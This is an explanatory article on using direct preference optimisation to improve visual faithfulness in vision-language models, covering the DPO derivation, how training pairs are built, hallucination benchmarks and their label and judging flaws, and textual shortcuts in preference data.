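# Direct preference optimisation for visual faithfulness: what it improves, where it fails, and how the training pairs decide the result

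## Direct preference optimisation and how it is applied to images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* for text-only models. By the end of that year, researchers were applying it to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. They aimed to improve visual faithfulness, meaning that everything the answer states about the image is true of it. A statement that the image does not support is a hallucination, such as mentioning a dog that is not there or giving the wrong colour for a car. How much DPO improves faithfulness depends heavily on the training pairs, especially on where the rejected answers come from.

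### How an image becomes text

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connecting module converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The common type of encoder, described in Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), cuts the image into small squares, of 16 by 16 pixels for instance, and maps each square to a vector. A transformer, the kind of network also used in language models, then processes all the vectors together, so that each one includes information from the rest of the image. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens because the language model reads them in one sequence with the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words).

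LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is one of the simplest examples of this layout, and much of the research on DPO tests its successor, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and its language model is Vicuna. A single matrix connects the two by converting each image vector to the length of a word vector. Liu and colleagues first trained only this matrix, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 questions and instructions with answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) still uses this layout, with a newer encoder and Qwen3 as the language model.

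The answer comes out one token at a time. If m is the image, q the prompt and y an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the model's probability for the whole answer is a product:

p(y | m, q) = p(y₁ | m, q) · p(y₂ | m, q, y₁) · p(y₃ | m, q, y₁, y₂) · …

Every factor depends on the image, but also on the prompt and all the words already written. No step in the procedure checks a finished sentence against the image. If the preceding words make "glove" very likely after "baseball", the model can write "glove" even when nothing in the image vectors indicates one.

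### Where the false statements come from

Sometimes the cause is weak perception, where the visual tokens lack a detail or the model fails to combine the details. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a fridge that held yogurt and, separately, strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, the model answered "yes". They suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the objects but missing how they relate. A single example can't establish this, since the model may have answered "yes" because fridges often contain strawberry yogurt.

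The language model picks up expectations of this kind from the large amount of text it is trained on before it is given any images, and training on images can add more. Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write LLaVA's 158,000 training answers. They gave GPT-4 captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, but not the images, and told it to write as if it could see them. Where GPT-4 filled gaps from general knowledge, LLaVA learned to reproduce statements that the image didn't support.

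In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with a benchmark named HalluScope. It has two sets of 3,000 images and four questions for each image. For a photograph of a baseball game, the questions are whether there is a baseball bat (there is), whether there is a statue (there is not), whether there is a baseball cap (plausible, but absent), and what logo appears on the batter's cap. The right response to the last question is to point out that there is no cap. The researchers chose the plausible object by calculating which absent object most typically goes with the things in the picture. The percentages of correct responses below are for the set whose objects come from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-checked labels.

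| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | Question assumes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 in the first column and zero in the second. All five models do well in both, so their encoders evidently supply enough information to recognise ordinary objects. Accuracy drops when the absent object is one that fits the scene, and drops much further when the question assumes it is present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that text, especially the wording of the prompt, causes more hallucination than poor perception does.

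I̶t is a reasonable conclusion with a soft spot.

The first three are yes-or-no questions, but the fourth is open-ended and a language model graded the responses, so the change in format may explain part of the last drop. Weak perception also remains a problem. In the second set, where an object detector supplied a wider range of objects, Molmo identified the unrelated object as absent only 76.5% of the time.

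Other work supports this. *NoLan* (2026) finds that LLaVA's encoder can detect objects accurately on its own while the full model still hallucinates, and attributes this to the language model's expectations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests models on 20 categories of questions about images without providing the images. The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

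A model that can detect that the cap is missing but still describes its logo may not need better visual perception. It already gives the true answer some probability but gives the false one too much, and DPO shifts probability from one answer to another.

### From a reward to a loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, write the goal with the image included:

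maximise E[ r(m, q, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

Here r is the reward and E is the average over images, prompts and the model's answers. The reference model, p_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / p_ref) over the trained model's answers, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores mean little, or it could end up giving only a handful of high-scoring answers.

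This problem has an exact solution. For a given image and prompt, maximising the average of r − β log(p / p_ref) is the same as minimising the average of log(p / p_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution over answers:

p_opt(y | m, q) = p_ref(y | m, q) · exp( r(m, q, y) / β ) / Z(m, q)

The normalising term Z(m, q) is the sum of p_ref(y | m, q) · exp( r(m, q, y) / β ) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL( p ‖ p_opt ) − log Z(m, q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals p_opt, so p_opt is the best possible model for this objective. It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to the reward and then renormalised.

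Nobody can compute Z(m, q), since it runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(m, q, y) = β log[ p_opt(y | m, q) / p_ref(y | m, q) ] + β log Z(m, q)

The implicit reward is the first term on the right, with p_opt replaced by the model being trained. It is positive when that model gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the probability is lower.

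The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to connect rewards with preferences. It assumes the probability that a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. This probability is σ( r(m, q, y_w) − r(m, q, y_l) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when y_w's reward is higher by 2.

In that difference the preferred answer brings in + β log Z(m, q) and the rejected answer − β log Z(m, q). Both answers belong to the same image and the same prompt, so this is the same number twice, and it cancels. With two different images there would be two different sums, Z(m, q) and Z(m′, q), and no general reason for them to be equal. For answer pairs, only the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is left. This is the margin, and the DPO loss for a pair is

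L = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q) ] − β log[ p(y_l | m, q) / p_ref(y_l | m, q) ] )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Computing L for each pair takes four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the reference model, and requires no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that using an implicit reward loses no generality if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, because for any reward function, some model's implicit reward produces the same preferences.

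*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same loss and applies it to images. The image is included only as a condition, alongside the prompt, and the formula does not force the model to use it. If the wording of the answers is enough to tell the preferred one from the rejected one, the loss can fall even when the model ignores the image.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers and uses no rejected ones. Online reinforcement learning has the model write new answers during training and scores them. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, so it takes less computation than online methods. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that proximal policy optimisation, the standard online method, needs both a reward model and a "critic" model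 that estimates expected reward.

### One pair in numbers

For the baseball photograph and the question about the logo on the cap, suppose the preferred answer is that the batter wears no cap, and the rejected answer names a team's logo. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

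After some training, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about one-twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, and the loss has dropped to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

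A β of 0.5 would turn the same shifts into a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, so moving further from the reference model could lower the loss only slightly. This is how β limits how far the model moves from the reference, even though the loss has no KL term. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. Wang and colleagues and Khayatan and colleagues both used 0.1 for images.

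The margin would also be 0.5 if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected answer's by 6. The loss is the same in these cases, and Wang and colleagues report that the preferred answer often becomes less likely during training, an effect called likelihood displacement.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). For the pair above, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.38. The weight is close to zero for pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, and above 0.5 for pairs that it orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight, it answered requests for a summary with long runs of the word "when".

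### What goes into a pair

The derivation takes the pairs as given, so whoever makes them can choose what the two halves share. Most pairs vary the answer and keep the image and prompt fixed, as in the loss above. A pair can instead keep the answer fixed and vary the image, with one half using a matching image and the other an altered or different one. It can also vary both, setting a matching image and answer against another image with another answer.

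When the rejected half of a pair, or negative, is an answer, it comes from one of three sources. It can be the model's own faulty answer, which a person or a stronger model corrects to produce the preferred answer. It can be a correct answer to which another model has deliberately added an error. Or the model can write several answers for a judge to rank, and a lower-ranked one becomes the negative, even if the one ranked above it also contains mistakes. Yang and colleagues classify the published methods by these sources and attribute much of the difference in the methods' results to them.

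In practice people mix these approaches. Khayatan and colleagues used DPO to treat the weakness that HalluScope had exposed. They obtained many of their negatives by adding a false hint to the prompt, for example that an absent object was present. They then paired the original prompt, without the hint, with the model's response as the rejected answer. The model wrote this answer itself, but might not have made the same mistake without the hint. For some other questions, a separate language model wrote false answers that gave a real object the wrong attributes. For long descriptions, when only one of the two answers came from a prompt with a hint, the answers tended to differ in length as well as in truth, and the model could learn to write very short or very long descriptions. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which both answers came from prompts with hints, a correct hint for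 the preferred answer and a false one for the rejected answer.

After training on 20,000 such pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 83.5% of false assumptions, up from 5.9%, on average over both sets of HalluScope images. Its accuracy on plausible absent objects rose from 58.5% to 76.5%, but it recognised fewer of the objects that were present (87.4%, down from 94.9%). On CP-Bench, a separate benchmark, its score on questions that correctly assume an object is present fell from 100% to 75.5%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a greater tendency to deny that objects are present, even when they are.

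Khayatan and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO on a mix of pairs that followed an earlier method, Antidote, and searched for the best settings for it. That version rejected 81.8% of false assumptions, nearly as many, but scored 53.9% on plausible absent objects, worse than before any preference training.

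## How visual faithfulness is measured

The model of Khayatan and colleagues had started to deny objects that were in the image. A benchmark that asked only about absent objects would have missed this and recorded the model as a success. All the usual benchmarks have similar gaps. In some, the model describes an image freely and a program counts the objects it gets wrong. In others, the model answers questions, and either a program compares the answers with a key or a language model grades them.

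### False objects in a description

Most counts of false objects derive from CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program matches words in the description to the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, so that "player" counts as "person". It counts an object as a hallucination if the object appears in neither the outlines that annotators drew on the image nor the captions that people wrote for it. Checking only one of these records produces too many hallucinations in the count, because each record omits some objects.

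CHAIR comes in two versions, which papers write as CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s:

object-level CHAIR = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

response-level CHAIR = responses with at least one hallucinated object / all responses

Neither version detects when a description gives a real car the wrong colour or invents an object outside the 80 kinds, such as a lamp. The response-level version also depends heavily on length, even when the model is equally reliable about each object. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being false, a description with five objects has a 23% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.95⁵), and one with twenty objects has a 64% chance.

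In practice the object-level rate rises with length too. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for "a short caption" and for "a brief description", which mean nearly the same thing. LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer with the "brief description" prompt. Its object-level CHAIR rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its response-level CHAIR from 32.7% to 62.7%. The change of wording also reversed the object-level ranking of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT. InstructBLIP did best with both prompts, at about 2.5%, but with the "brief description" prompt its captions were less than a tenth as long as LLaVA's. *REVAL* (2025) attributes the good results of another model, BLIP2-Flan-T5-XL, to its brevity.

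Object HalBench applies CHAIR to 300 test cases with eight different prompts, and uses a language model to help find the objects mentioned. Results from different papers are still hard to compare. Wang and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5-7B with no further training twice, once with figures from earlier work and once with their own. The response-level rates nearly agree (53.6% and 54.7%), but the object-level rates are 25.2% and 15.9%. This object-level difference is larger than the improvement Wang and colleagues obtain from training, so a result on Object HalBench means little without a baseline from the same set-up.

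Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, call both the original CHAIR procedure and Object HalBench significantly noisy, and show descriptions in which invented objects went undetected. In their view, a better CHAIR score depends strongly on which kinds of hallucination the benchmark catches. They left CHAIR scores out of their main results and reported coverage, the share of objects in the image that the answer mentions.

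### Better scores from saying less

Coverage matters because the easiest way to avoid false statements is to make fewer statements. Suppose annotators have labelled ten objects in an image. Before training, the model names ten objects, of which eight are real. The table compares this result with two ways training could remove every hallucination.

| Description | Objects named | Real objects named | Hallucinated | Coverage |
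|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 8 | 20% | 80% |
| After training, shorter | 5 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| After training, errors removed | 8 | 8 | 0% | 80% |

Both trained models get a perfect CHAIR score. The one with the shorter description has dropped two false objects but also three true ones, and the loss of the true ones shows only in the coverage column. Amirloo and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hallucinate less by giving more concise and arguably less useful answers. They call coverage "recall" and measure it on descriptions that are supposed to be comprehensive.

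AMBER's description task uses 1,000 images with detailed object labels. Wang and colleagues report four scores from it: a variant of CHAIR, coverage, the share of responses that contain a hallucination, and a "cognition" score for hallucinations that people are also prone to. AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that AMBER doesn't need a language model as judge, which removes one source of disagreement between papers.

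Wang and colleagues tested two models before any preference training, and the gap between them varied widely by measure. Bunny-v1.0-3B covered 75.6% of the labelled objects, but 64.9% of its responses contained a hallucination. LLaVA-1.5-7B covered only 51.8%, with hallucinations in 34.7% of its responses. Their scores on AMBER's variant of CHAIR were much closer, at 9.8% for Bunny and 7.4% for LLaVA, so much of Bunny's apparent unreliability is probably due to its descriptions including more. Which model is better depends on what the description is for.

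Coverage is still a crude check. In the example above, a bare list of ten nouns would score 100%, and a description would lose no points for leaving out colours, positions and actions.

### Yes-or-no questions

CHAIR scores change with the wording of the prompt and the length of the answer, so Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid both problems. It asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The most common version asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

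The three sets of 3,000 questions use the same images and the same present objects but different absent ones. The "random" set contains randomly chosen absent objects, the "popular" set contains the most frequent objects in COCO, and the "adversarial" set contains those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a mouse. Li and colleagues chose these sets because models tend to invent common objects. For the four models they examined, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most frequent. With two further image collections, POPE has 27,000 questions in all, according to *Mask What Matters* (2026).

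Researchers report either accuracy or F1. Precision (P) is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall (R) is the share of present objects that get a "yes", and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 66.7% even though its answers give no information about the image. MultiModal-GPT scored almost exactly that on the random set in Li and colleagues' tests. Recall here is easier to achieve than coverage in a description, because the question already names the object and the model only has to agree.

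POPE tests for errors about whether objects are present, which *H-POPE* (2024) describes as coarse-grained hallucination. Li and colleagues, who introduced POPE, left attributes, numbers and positions to later work. POPE also cannot detect unprompted content that a model adds when it writes a paragraph.

### Errors in POPE's answer key

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models plateaued at a POPE score between 86 and 88, even as scores on other benchmarks improved. They checked 100 answers that POPE had counted as wrong and found an incorrect or disputable label in as many as 20%. Some disputes were about definitions, such as whether a truck is a car. They thought good models could plausibly exceed 90% without those questions.

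Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, then had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been labelled "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard for a laptop. Of the questions originally labelled "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, though the ambiguous share rose to 7.3% in the adversarial set. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and discards the ambiguous questions.

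These figures partly explain the plateau. A model that answered every clear question correctly and agreed with the original answer key on half of the ambiguous ones would get about 90% accuracy. To score much higher, it would have to reproduce the annotators' mistakes or use their definitions.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. The table shows each model's average F1 over the three sets, with its rank in brackets, and how often it answered "yes" to the original questions.

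| Model | POPE F1 | RePOPE F1 | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 41.2% |

Only 1.4 points separated the top twelve models on the original labels, so small changes in score could produce large changes in rank. Still, the models that rose were those that say "yes" less often. InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 present objects by the original labels but only 78 by the corrected ones. Under the original labels, some correct statements that an object is absent count as errors, and preference training often makes models more willing to say that something is absent. Part of the harm that POPE shows after such training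 may therefore be an artefact of the labels.

Scores also depend on how the evaluation determines the model's answer. A common shortcut is to compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first token, without generating any text. But the vocabulary contains several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B began all 9,000 of its answers with a capitalised token that includes the space. On the adversarial set, comparing the lower-case tokens without a space misclassified 924 of 1,644 "No" answers as "yes" and reduced F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%.

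Jayakumar and Thilak then looked at six papers on reducing hallucination. The papers report adversarial F1 scores from 73.5% to 82.1% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, and none states how it read the model's answers. Five of the six report an improvement smaller than the 6.1 points that the choice of tokens alone can produce. Jayakumar and Thilak acknowledge that this does not prove any of the papers used the wrong tokens. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the spread, and Jayakumar and Thilak's own runs used a compressed copy of the model. An improvement over a baseline measured in the same way may well be real, but comparing one paper's result with another's baseline is much riskier.

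Current models have little room left to improve on POPE. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) measured the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small recent model, at 92.1% on the random set, 89.1% on the popular set and 87.6% on the adversarial set. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model more than three times as large, scores 88.3%, 86.0% and 83.1%, calculated from Jayakumar and Thilak's counts. Ding and Zhang's system lets the small model answer easy questions alone and passes the rest to a larger one. Under POPE's labels, 234 of the answers that the small model settled from the whole image were wrong. RePOPE reverses the label for 137 of these and discards 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 actual errors. On the corrected labels, the whole system scores 96.8%, 94.7% and 93.7%.

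Neuhaus and Hein had already concluded that correcting the labels does little to reduce this saturation, and they recommended adding benchmarks whose absent objects are harder to rule out, such as DASH-B. Nearly perfect accuracy on simple questions doesn't carry over to harder ones, as the drop on HalluScope's questions with false assumptions showed. *REVAL* found that even the best models of its time, including GPT-4o, hallucinated in over 10% of their responses on HQH, another hallucination benchmark.

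### Language models as judges

Open-ended answers about colours, numbers or relations need a grader that can interpret them. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 scores each answer from zero to six and judges whether it contains a hallucination, and the benchmark reports the average score and the hallucination rate. GPT-4 works from a reference answer and a short list of the kinds of object in the picture, without seeing the picture itself.

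Amirloo and colleagues give examples of the judge's errors. When asked how many people were in a photograph, a model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children". The reference answer was also four, but the judge marked the response as a hallucination because its notes did not mention a man or two children. In another case, a model invented a side view of a backpack and the judge did not flag it. When the researchers compared two models on the benchmark, they disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases.

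They therefore made MMHal-Bench-V, which keeps the same questions and grading instructions but uses GPT-4o as the judge and shows it the image. When they checked its verdicts against their own, it matched real hallucinations better. The change can reverse a conclusion. After one form of preference training, LLaVA-1.6-7B's score fell from 2.95 to 2.88 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.94 with the judge that saw the image. A text-only judge penalises correct detail that its reference lacks and so favours models that say less, which is a problem when evaluating preference training.

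Letting the judge see the image doesn't solve the problem of the benchmark's small size. With 96 questions, one answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. At a rate near 55%, typical of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about ten points in either direction. Testing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but a gap of two or three points is still a net difference of only two or three answers.

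Some newer benchmarks are published with checks of their labels and judge. For *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether false premises lead models to hallucinate, human reviewers examined 200 cases and found that 95.3% of the labels for present objects and 99.1% of those for absent objects were valid. They also graded the responses without knowing the automatic verdict, and agreed with the judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, 95.5% of the time. Amirloo and colleagues agreed with the text-only judge of MMHal-Bench in only 78% of cases, though the questions and models were different.

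## Training with the images removed

The DPO loss can fall even when a model ignores the image, which raises the question of whether the training needs images at all. Wang and colleagues trained the same small model twice on the same preference pairs, once with the images and once without, and the two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. They attribute this to unconditional preference, in which the model learns the preference from the text alone.

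### One model trained twice

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, which has SigLIP as its vision encoder and Phi-2 as its language model. They took 10,000 preference pairs from the 80,000 used for Silkie, an earlier project that applied DPO to a vision-language model. Twelve models had written the answers, and GPT-4V, which can read images, had graded them, so the labels depended on the images, at least in principle.

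Wang and colleagues trained the first version of Bunny with ordinary DPO for three passes through the data. For the second, they deleted every image from the pairs, so the model learned only from the prompt and the two answers. Bunny scored 2.11 out of six on MMHal-Bench before training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. The version trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

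Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO showed no upward trend on MMHal-Bench as the number of training pairs grew. A version with an added image contrast, a training term that compares a matching image with an altered one, kept improving. They conclude that a larger dataset can't make up for a loss that lets the model neglect the image.

The near-equal scores are less striking because ordinary DPO had achieved so little. It lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers out of 96. The score for questions about the environment in the picture rose from 2.25 to 4.25, enough on its own to lift the overall score by 0.25. The overall score rose by only 0.17, so the other seven categories, taken together, got slightly worse. If training with images brought almost no measurable benefit, there was almost no benefit to lose by removing them. A large improvement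 that survived without the images would have been much stronger evidence.

Other results support the same conclusion. Bunny's score on questions with a false premise rose only from 0.83 to 1.50 out of six after ordinary DPO, and Wang and colleagues print examples in which it accepts the false description or makes an educated guess. LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the same 10,000 pairs with their images, hallucinated in 65% of its MMHal-Bench answers, up from 57%, although it improved on Object HalBench.

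The no-image comparison covers one model with three billion parameters, one dataset and one small benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test more models to know how far their findings extend. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

### Why the loss allows it

A training pair might use a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the counter?" The preferred answer is "A green kettle and two cups." The rejected answer is "A green kettle and two cups, which suggests that a family is about to share a warm and pleasant afternoon." Without seeing the photograph, anyone can guess which answer a careful judge preferred. If padding like this distinguishes the rejected answers throughout a dataset, the model can increase the margin on nearly every pair just by making padding less likely.

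If the rejected answer is instead "A red kettle and two cups," the model can no longer infer the label from the text, provided that red is the right colour as often as green across the dataset. It has to use the image to order this pair correctly.

A short calculation shows how much of the loss a text feature can remove. Suppose the feature picks out the preferred answer in a share *a* of the pairs, and the model learns a margin of the same size in favour of that feature everywhere. The average loss is lowest when the margin is log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and its value there is

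−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 the loss is 0.693, the same as at the start of training, so the feature is useless. With *a* = 0.9 the best margin is 2.2 and the loss is 0.325. With *a* = 0.99 the loss is 0.056. If the feature is right every time, a reward that ignores the image can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

The shortcut also weakens the training signal from everything else in those pairs. A pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2. Once the model has used padding to reach that margin on nine-tenths of the pairs, those pairs have a fifth of their original influence, including on what the model learns about kettles and cups.

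The model may still use the image. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a reward that doesn't depend on the image multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor for every image. For example, training might make the answer "the batter is not wearing a cap" five times as likely, relative to a description of the cap's logo, whatever the photograph shows.

| Photograph | Odds of denial to description, before | After |
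|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 : 4 | 5 : 4 |
| Cap in plain view | 1 : 50 | 1 : 10 |
| Cap half hidden | 1 : 3 | 5 : 3 |

The likelier answer has changed from wrong to right for the first photograph, stayed right for the second, and changed from right to wrong for the third. The shift is the same in all three cases, and the results differ entirely because of what the reference model already detected. Preference training without images can therefore produce a real improvement on questions about absent objects, but it also produces more false denials. If a benchmark score holds up when the images are removed from training, the model may still detect objects well but have learned only a general habit from its preference pairs.

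### Reward models that recognise edited text

Amirloo and colleagues found what looks like a textual shortcut while training reward models. They trained each model on one or two public preference datasets, then measured how often it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on unseen pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In POVID, the preferred answers are original texts and the rejected ones are the same texts with errors added by GPT-4V. In RLHF-V, the rejected answers are the originals and the preferred ones are human corrections of them. VLFeedback, the 80,000-pair dataset used to train Silkie, contains ranked answers from different models.

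| Base model | Trained on | Accuracy on POVID | On RLHF-V | On VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |

The accuracies of 24% and 12% are far below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model that is right only 12% of the time has learned a reliable cue but applies it the wrong way round, since reversing its choices would make it right 88% of the time. Truthfulness can hardly be the cue, because the preferred answer is meant to be the more truthful one in both datasets. But the original text is the preferred answer in POVID and the rejected one in RLHF-V, and Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned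 to recognise it.

Another of their measurements makes this more plausible. When they prompted LLaVA-1.6-7B to judge held-out pairs from the same datasets, it chose the preferred answer in 93% of POVID pairs and 82% of RLHF-V pairs. When they trained it as a reward model on POVID, it reached 99% on POVID but 34% on RLHF-V. Evidently the base model could distinguish better from worse answers in RLHF-V fairly well, and the reward model applied a rule that fails there.

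Training on both datasets together removes the simplest version of the shortcut, because the original text is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. LLaVA-1.6-7B then scored 97% and 68%. It could still have learned to tell which dataset a pair came from and apply the matching rule, and its 63% on VLFeedback is weak evidence that it had learned to judge answers in general.

The shortcut may have affected reinforcement learning. When Amirloo and colleagues used the POVID reward model, the answers collapsed during training with both algorithms they tried. Training with the VLFeedback reward model was stable but did not reliably beat plain DPO. Runs that achieved higher reward also did no better on the benchmarks than runs that stayed closer to the reference model, as one would expect if the reward was only loosely connected with answer quality.

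This evidence about DPO is indirect. The reward models were separate from the model that writes the answers, and nobody removed the images from their input, so the edited-text explanation remains a hypothesis. But DPO learns from the same pairs, so it could also use any cue in the text. Amirloo and colleagues also have a more direct result. For their own experiments, they asked GPT-4 to write rejected answers with errors that a person could not spot without looking back at the image. In side experiments, DPO produced worse models when a less capable model added the errors or when the rejected answers contained obvious tags.

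### Photographs with an expected object removed

A model that has learned to rely on the image should stop mentioning a sink once it is covered up. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark, which is based on this idea, and tests earlier preference-trained models on it.

They started from COCO photographs and used Grounding DINO, a model that finds named objects in images, to locate an object from COCO's 80 categories. They masked the object and ran the detector again, repeating this until it found nothing. They then had a vision-language model write ten detailed descriptions of the masked image, and kept the image if at least five mentioned the missing object. The final set of about 800 images contains only those that fooled every model in a group drawn from LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen-VL family. The missing objects are typical of their scenes,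 such as sinks in bathrooms, boats by the water and trains on railway tracks.

The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the model is asked directly whether the masked object is visible, and in the other it is asked for a description. The table shows how often, as a percentage, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said the object was there after different kinds of preference training. mDPO, which Wang and colleagues proposed, and Re-Align both contrast images. SENTINEL compares single sentences that follow the same opening. HA-DPO and HSA-DPO are other DPO methods aimed at hallucination. A dash means the comparison did not include that method at that model size.

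| Training | 7B, asked directly | 7B, describing | 13B, asked directly | 13B, describing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| HA-DPO | 45.2 | 63.4 | – | – |
| mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Re-Align | 49.9 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 51.1 |
| SENTINEL | 38.3 | 38.8 | 56.8 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | – | – | 46.2 | 35.0 |
| HSA-DPO | – | – | 45.3 | 28.2 |
| HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 17.5 |

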